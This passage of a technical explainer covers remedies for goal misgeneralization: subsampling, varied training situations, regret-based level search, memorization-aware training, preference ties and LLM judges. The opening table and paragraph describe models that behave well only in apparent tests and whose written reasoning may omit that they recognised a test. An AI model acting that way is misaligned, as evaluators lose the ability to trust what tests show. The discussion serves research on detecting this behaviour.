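| Behaves well only in apparent tests, exceptions neglected | Bad conduct | Bad conduct | Good conduct |
| Behaves well only in apparent tests, exceptions memorized | Good conduct | Bad conduct | Good conduct |
| Behaves well in general | Good conduct | Good conduct | Good conduct |

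The middle column of results is the hardest to obtain. If the model recognizes the new ordinary-looking situations as tests, it will behave well in them whichever rule it follows, and its written reasoning may not mention what it noticed. Developers could take such situations from real use, disconnect the tools so that the model's actions have no effect, and check that the model can't distinguish them from the originals better than chance.

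## Choosing a change to the data or the training objective

A developer's choice of remedy depends mostly on what they know. If they can name the proxy and label its exceptions, they can rebalance the training data. Without knowing the proxy, they may still be able to generate new situations and search them for failures. If they have only a fixed dataset, they can look for examples that a model gets wrong unless it has trained on them.

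All these methods need correct labels or rewards in situations where the proxy and the intended goal differ. If raters reward the pleasing answer whenever it differs from the correct one, giving their ratings more influence will strengthen the proxy. Checking a sample of the ratings before choosing a method is therefore worthwhile.

### When the developer knows the proxy

Reweighting is the simplest option, but it loses its effect once a model fits every example by a wide margin. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with *subsampling*, which discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 56 images in each of the four groups, less than 5% of the dataset.

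For large models, subsampling worked much better than reweighting. On CelebA, subsampling kept only 3.4% of the photographs, yet a large network trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best small network, trained on all the photographs with reweighting, had a worst-group error of 25.6%. The two networks' average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. Larger models also did better on the worst group with subsampling, whereas they did worse with reweighting.

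The number of examples a model must memorize helps explain the difference. In the artificial data, a model using the spurious rule had to memorize 300 of the 3,000 examples, and a model using the core rule had to memorize about 476. Suppose we keep all 300 exceptions but only 300 ordinary examples. The spurious rule still leaves 300 to memorize, but the core rule now leaves only about 95. Reweighting the original data would not change either number.

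Subsampling can help even if the core feature always matches the label. In a balanced dataset, the spurious feature matches the label in half the examples, so relying on it makes those examples easier to fit and the other half harder.

When subsampling, the developer has to balance the data by group, which requires labels for both the spurious feature and the answer. Balancing only the classes can throw away exceptions, as it did on Waterbirds in LaBonte and colleagues' experiments. An agent also needs ordinary situations to learn its skills, so discarding 95% of them could leave it incompetent. If subsampling fails, error on new exceptions will stay high, or average performance will drop because too little data remains.

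#### Repeating scenarios or varying them

For an agent, adding distinguishing situations is often more practical than removing ordinary ones. The classifier results suggest that the added situations should differ from one another. Giving one situation 50 times the weight is much like showing it 50 times, so the agent still has only one case to memorize. If a developer instead adds 1,000 different situations, an agent that follows the proxy has 1,000 more cases to memorize, and learning the intended goal may become easier by comparison.

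This is an inference from classifiers, but researchers could test it in the coin game with a fixed set of 100,000 levels. One agent would train with 20 levels where the coin is misplaced, each shown 50 times as often as an ordinary level. Another would train with 1,000 such levels, each shown at the normal rate. Both agents would spend about 1% of their training on misplaced coins. If the inference is right, the first agent will collect misplaced coins mainly in levels it has trained on, while the second will also collect them in new levels. If they do equally well in new levels, repetition isn't the problem.

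Variety in the training data also has to break the link between the proxy and the reward. In the robot experiments by Xing and colleagues, extra camera viewpoints did not help when each task had its own viewpoints.

Related evidence comes from preference data, where one language model often writes the preferred answers and another the rejected ones. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues that spurious features are more likely to emerge when the answers come from a few such pairs of models than from a large, diverse pool. In its experiments, training on answers from a single pair looked substantially different from training on a pool, which the paper attributes to systematic signals in the single-pair data besides the intended preference. The paper did not compare repeated exceptions with varied ones, so it supports the inference only indirectly.

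### When the developer can generate new situations

A developer who doesn't know the proxy can have a program search for situations in which the agent does badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a search based on regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

An *adversary*, a program that chooses the training levels, looks for levels with high regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is high in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary chooses more of those mazes without needing any instructions about the corner.

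An adversary that searches for low returns instead could fail, because it might keep choosing a maze where a wall cuts the mouse off from the cheese. The mouse's return there is zero whatever it does. Its regret is also zero, because no policy could do better.

#### What Theorem 2 guarantees

The ideal version of this method finds the policy whose highest regret is as low as possible, which is called *minimax regret*. Theorem 2 concerns a policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of this ideal. For any mix of levels $\Lambda$ that the agent might meet in deployment, its return satisfies

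$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda) - \varepsilon.$$

The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has regret at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels, including the one in deployment.

The share of distinguishing levels in training doesn't appear in this bound. A slack of 0.01 could allow a loss of more than 0.475 in deployment under ordinary training, but at most 0.01 under minimax regret. That slack is much harder to reach under minimax regret, because the agent has to do well in every level instead of on average. The theorem also assumes that the adversary always finds the worst mix of levels. If it only comes close, the bound weakens in proportion to its error.

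The guarantee covers only levels that the developer can generate and reward correctly. An error in the reward could be especially harmful here. Suppose a mistaken rater gives an honest answer a low rating. The model would appear to have high regret, so the adversary would choose more questions like that one, and training would push the model towards the rater's mistake.

#### Searching by editing levels

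The most flexible method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested is called ACCEL. It keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret and repeats three steps:

1. Generate new levels from the usual training mix, estimate the agent's regret on them, and store those with the highest regret.
2. Train the agent on levels from the store and update their regret estimates.
3. Make small random changes to the levels just used for training, estimate the agent's regret on the altered versions, and store the ones with high regret.

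A simpler method, robust prioritized level replay, leaves out the third step. It can repeat a rare distinguishing level but can't produce variations of it.

Both methods need an estimate of the best achievable return. The researchers tried calculating it exactly, by solving each maze with a graph algorithm, and also tried a practical substitute, the highest return the agent has earned in that level.

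With the exact calculation, ACCEL avoided goal misgeneralization in all three mouse games at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%. In the corner game, every regret-based method succeeded at a 1% share, while ordinary training still produced agents that went to the corner. Most methods failed at some lower share, and the simpler search with the practical estimate was the least robust.

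In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so the adversary depended on the generator for the first example. When edits could create distinguishing levels, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even if the original mix contained none.

The practical estimate of regret failed badly in keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels in that game have few chests, so an agent is unlikely to earn a high return by chance. If the agent has never opened more than one of a level's three chests, the estimate is based on one chest as the best possible result, and an agent that still opens one appears to have no regret. The adversary did not choose distinguishing levels more often than ordinary training did.

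Developers could look for this failure by solving a sample of levels some other way and comparing the results with the estimates. For a language model, they would need to know how good the best possible answer is, which is hard to establish for an open-ended question. The mouse games don't test whether the method would work for language models.

Repeating stored levels could also give an agent more opportunity to memorize them. The edits should make this less likely, but low regret on stored levels doesn't rule it out. Developers still need to test the agent on unseen distinguishing levels.

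### When the developer has only a fixed dataset

Bayat and colleagues propose *memorization-aware training* (MAT) for developers who can't generate new situations and don't know which of their examples are exceptions. MAT starts with XRM's two networks, each trained on half the data, so every example gets a prediction from a network that did not train on it.

MAT converts these predictions into probabilities, corrects them for how often they match the labels, and adds their logarithms to the main classifier's scores during training. The loss on example $i$ is

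$$-\log\Big[\mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x_i) + \log \bar p(\cdot \mid x_i)\big)\Big]_{y_i},$$

where $f(x_i)$ contains the classifier's scores for each label, $\bar p$ contains the corrected probabilities, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

For example, suppose $\bar p$ gives a waterbird on land a 5% chance of being a waterbird. The correct label starts $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$ behind in log-odds, which the classifier has to make up to reach even odds. A waterbird over water might start 2.9 ahead. The added term already supplies what the background predicts, so the classifier gains less from learning the background again than from learning a feature that also works for exceptions.

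The table gives worst-group error on new examples. CivilComments is a dataset for detecting toxic comments. The last column shows results for the 2019 method that minimizes loss on the worst group. This method needs a group label for every training example.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | MAT, no group labels | MAT, group labels only for choosing the final model | Worst-group training, all labels |
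|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 33.6% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| CelebA | 45.7% | 10.1% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| MultiNLI | 32.1% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 26.6% |
| CivilComments | 32.8% | 31.9% | 26.0% | 26.2% |

MAT did very well on images without group labels, but it helped less on text and hardly at all on CivilComments. Much of the benefit seems to come from XRM. Using XRM to guess the groups and then training on the worst group gave errors similar to MAT's on the first three datasets and a lower error, 27.8%, on CivilComments.

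On Waterbirds, MAT also lowered the photographs' memorization scores overall compared with ordinary training, and the exceptions' scores no longer stood out.

The method assumes that held-out mistakes reveal the spurious feature. A wrong label also causes a held-out mistake, so MAT could push the classifier harder to fit mislabeled examples. The amount MAT adds to each score is also fixed, so by the same argument as for reweighting, its effect may fade if training continues until the margins are very large. Bayat and colleagues stop training when worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set no longer improves. Without group labels, they must estimate that accuracy from guessed groups, so a developer should check some of those guesses by hand.

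MAT needs a correct label for each example, and an agent's reward doesn't provide one. Reward models are a better fit because every preference pair has a label. Verhoeven and colleagues already calculated held-out predictions for such pairs to measure memorization. A developer could add those predictions to a reward model's scores and test whether it then more accurately ranks new exceptions, such as pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer.

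### Teaching a model to be indifferent

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) propose adding *ties* to the training data of models that learn from preferences. Ties are pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features, such as length or tone. The developer picks the "preferred" answer at random and trains on the pair as usual.

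If $m$ is how much more reward the model assigns to one answer than to the other, the average loss over both possible labels is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big], \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when $m$ is zero, and rises to 1.13 when $m$ is 2. The two answers have the same core features, so a linear model can reduce the loss only by relying less on the spurious ones.

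Moya and colleagues first prove that DPO can give spurious features weight even with unlimited preference data. This happens if preferred answers have more of a spurious feature on average, or if the feature is correlated with quality. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because it has the same pattern. They then prove that ties reduce the weight. In a simplified case where the spurious features vary equally in every direction,

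$$\frac{\text{spurious weight with ties}}{\text{spurious weight without ties}} \le \frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)\sigma_t^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data. The typical squared difference in spurious features is $\lambda$ for ordinary pairs and $\sigma_t^2$ for ties. If the squared difference is five times as large in ties, making 10% of the data ties cuts the spurious weight to at most 64% of its original size, and making 30% ties cuts it to at most 32%. The proof assumes a log-linear model that training changes only slightly.

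#### Tests on a language model

The researchers also tested ties on a small language model that recommends one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determine which hotel is better, while details such as building age and lobby size are spurious.

| Spurious details in the test | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the better hotel, as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
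| Unrelated to quality | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Favour the worse hotel | 64.2% | 86.7% |

Ties greatly reduced the model's reliance on the spurious details without lowering its accuracy under the original conditions. But the researchers knew which details were spurious and chose ties that differed strongly in them. In real preferences, spurious details are rarely so easy to separate from relevant ones.

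*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, examines which ties to use. The model learns nothing from a tie if it already gives both answers the same reward, so a simple rule is to choose the ties whose rewards differ most. The researchers tested this rule on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using a similar hotel task with the spurious pattern reversed at test time. With 500 ties, the rule gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for ties chosen at random.

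In another task, the safer of two answers was always better, and in training it usually contained more emojis. When the emoji pattern was reversed in the test, accuracy was 68.4% with the selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. Selecting the ties helped, but the model still got almost a third of the pairs wrong.

Training on a tie reduces the model's preference between those two answers, but the weight change can increase its reliance on spurious features elsewhere. In the log-linear experiments, the researchers could predict almost perfectly which ties would do this. The calculation requires knowing the spurious features, and for language models the researchers have to approximate it.

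*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a variant that marks the answer in the usually rejected style as preferred, rather than choosing the labels at random. It uses a weight that exactly cancels the average style bias at the start of training. This does not remove reliance that arises because style correlates with facts, so the method also has to limit how far training changes the model.

#### Who decides that two answers are equal

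Tie training depends on someone judging correctly that two answers are equally good. If one is better, training on the pair teaches the model to give less weight to whatever makes that answer better. An online discussion, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, considers a judge who can recognize only what looks good on careful inspection. The participants agree that ties can reduce a model's reliance on what looks good at a glance, but can't make its judgment better than the careful judge's. If the careful judge and the model make the same mistake, ties won't correct it.

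Memorization could be another problem. The theory describes what a model learns from a whole distribution of pairs, but a large model that sees the same ties repeatedly might memorize their random labels. Even if the data include both labels for each tie, the model could learn to be indifferent only between those particular answers. Developers can check for this by holding some ties out of training. Small reward differences on the training ties and large ones on the held-out ties would suggest memorization.

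### Asking a language model to judge the agent

Developers who have no reward for unusual situations might ask a language model to judge the agent's behavior there. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) tests this in the maze game where the cheese is always in or near the upper right corner.

The researchers paused training two-thirds of the way through and showed GPT-4 Turbo 300 of the agent's runs. In 80% of queries, its output noted that the cheese and its location always went together. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, and used GPT-4 to choose the better run in about 1,800 pairs. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it as the reward for the rest of training, in the original mazes.

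The resulting agents did better in new mazes for seven of the ten region sizes tested and about the same for the other three. The improvement was largest at size 4. There was none at size 1, where the cheese was always in the same place, so going to that place and going to the cheese earned the same reward in every training maze. A better judge would not solve that problem, but training in the more varied mazes could. The researchers did not do this because they wanted a method for developers who can't change the training environment or get its reward in new situations.

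GPT-4 correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese 77% of the time, on a sample where guessing would have given 50%. It was much better at judging the agent than at solving the mazes itself, which it could do only 10% of the time. Current models would probably judge more accurately, but their errors could still favor a proxy. For example, training may reward an agent for looking purposeful if the judge prefers runs that look that way.

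Overall accuracy would not reveal such a bias, since the judge could be right about nearly all ordinary runs. Developers need to check its choices on runs where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different results, using outcomes they can verify themselves.
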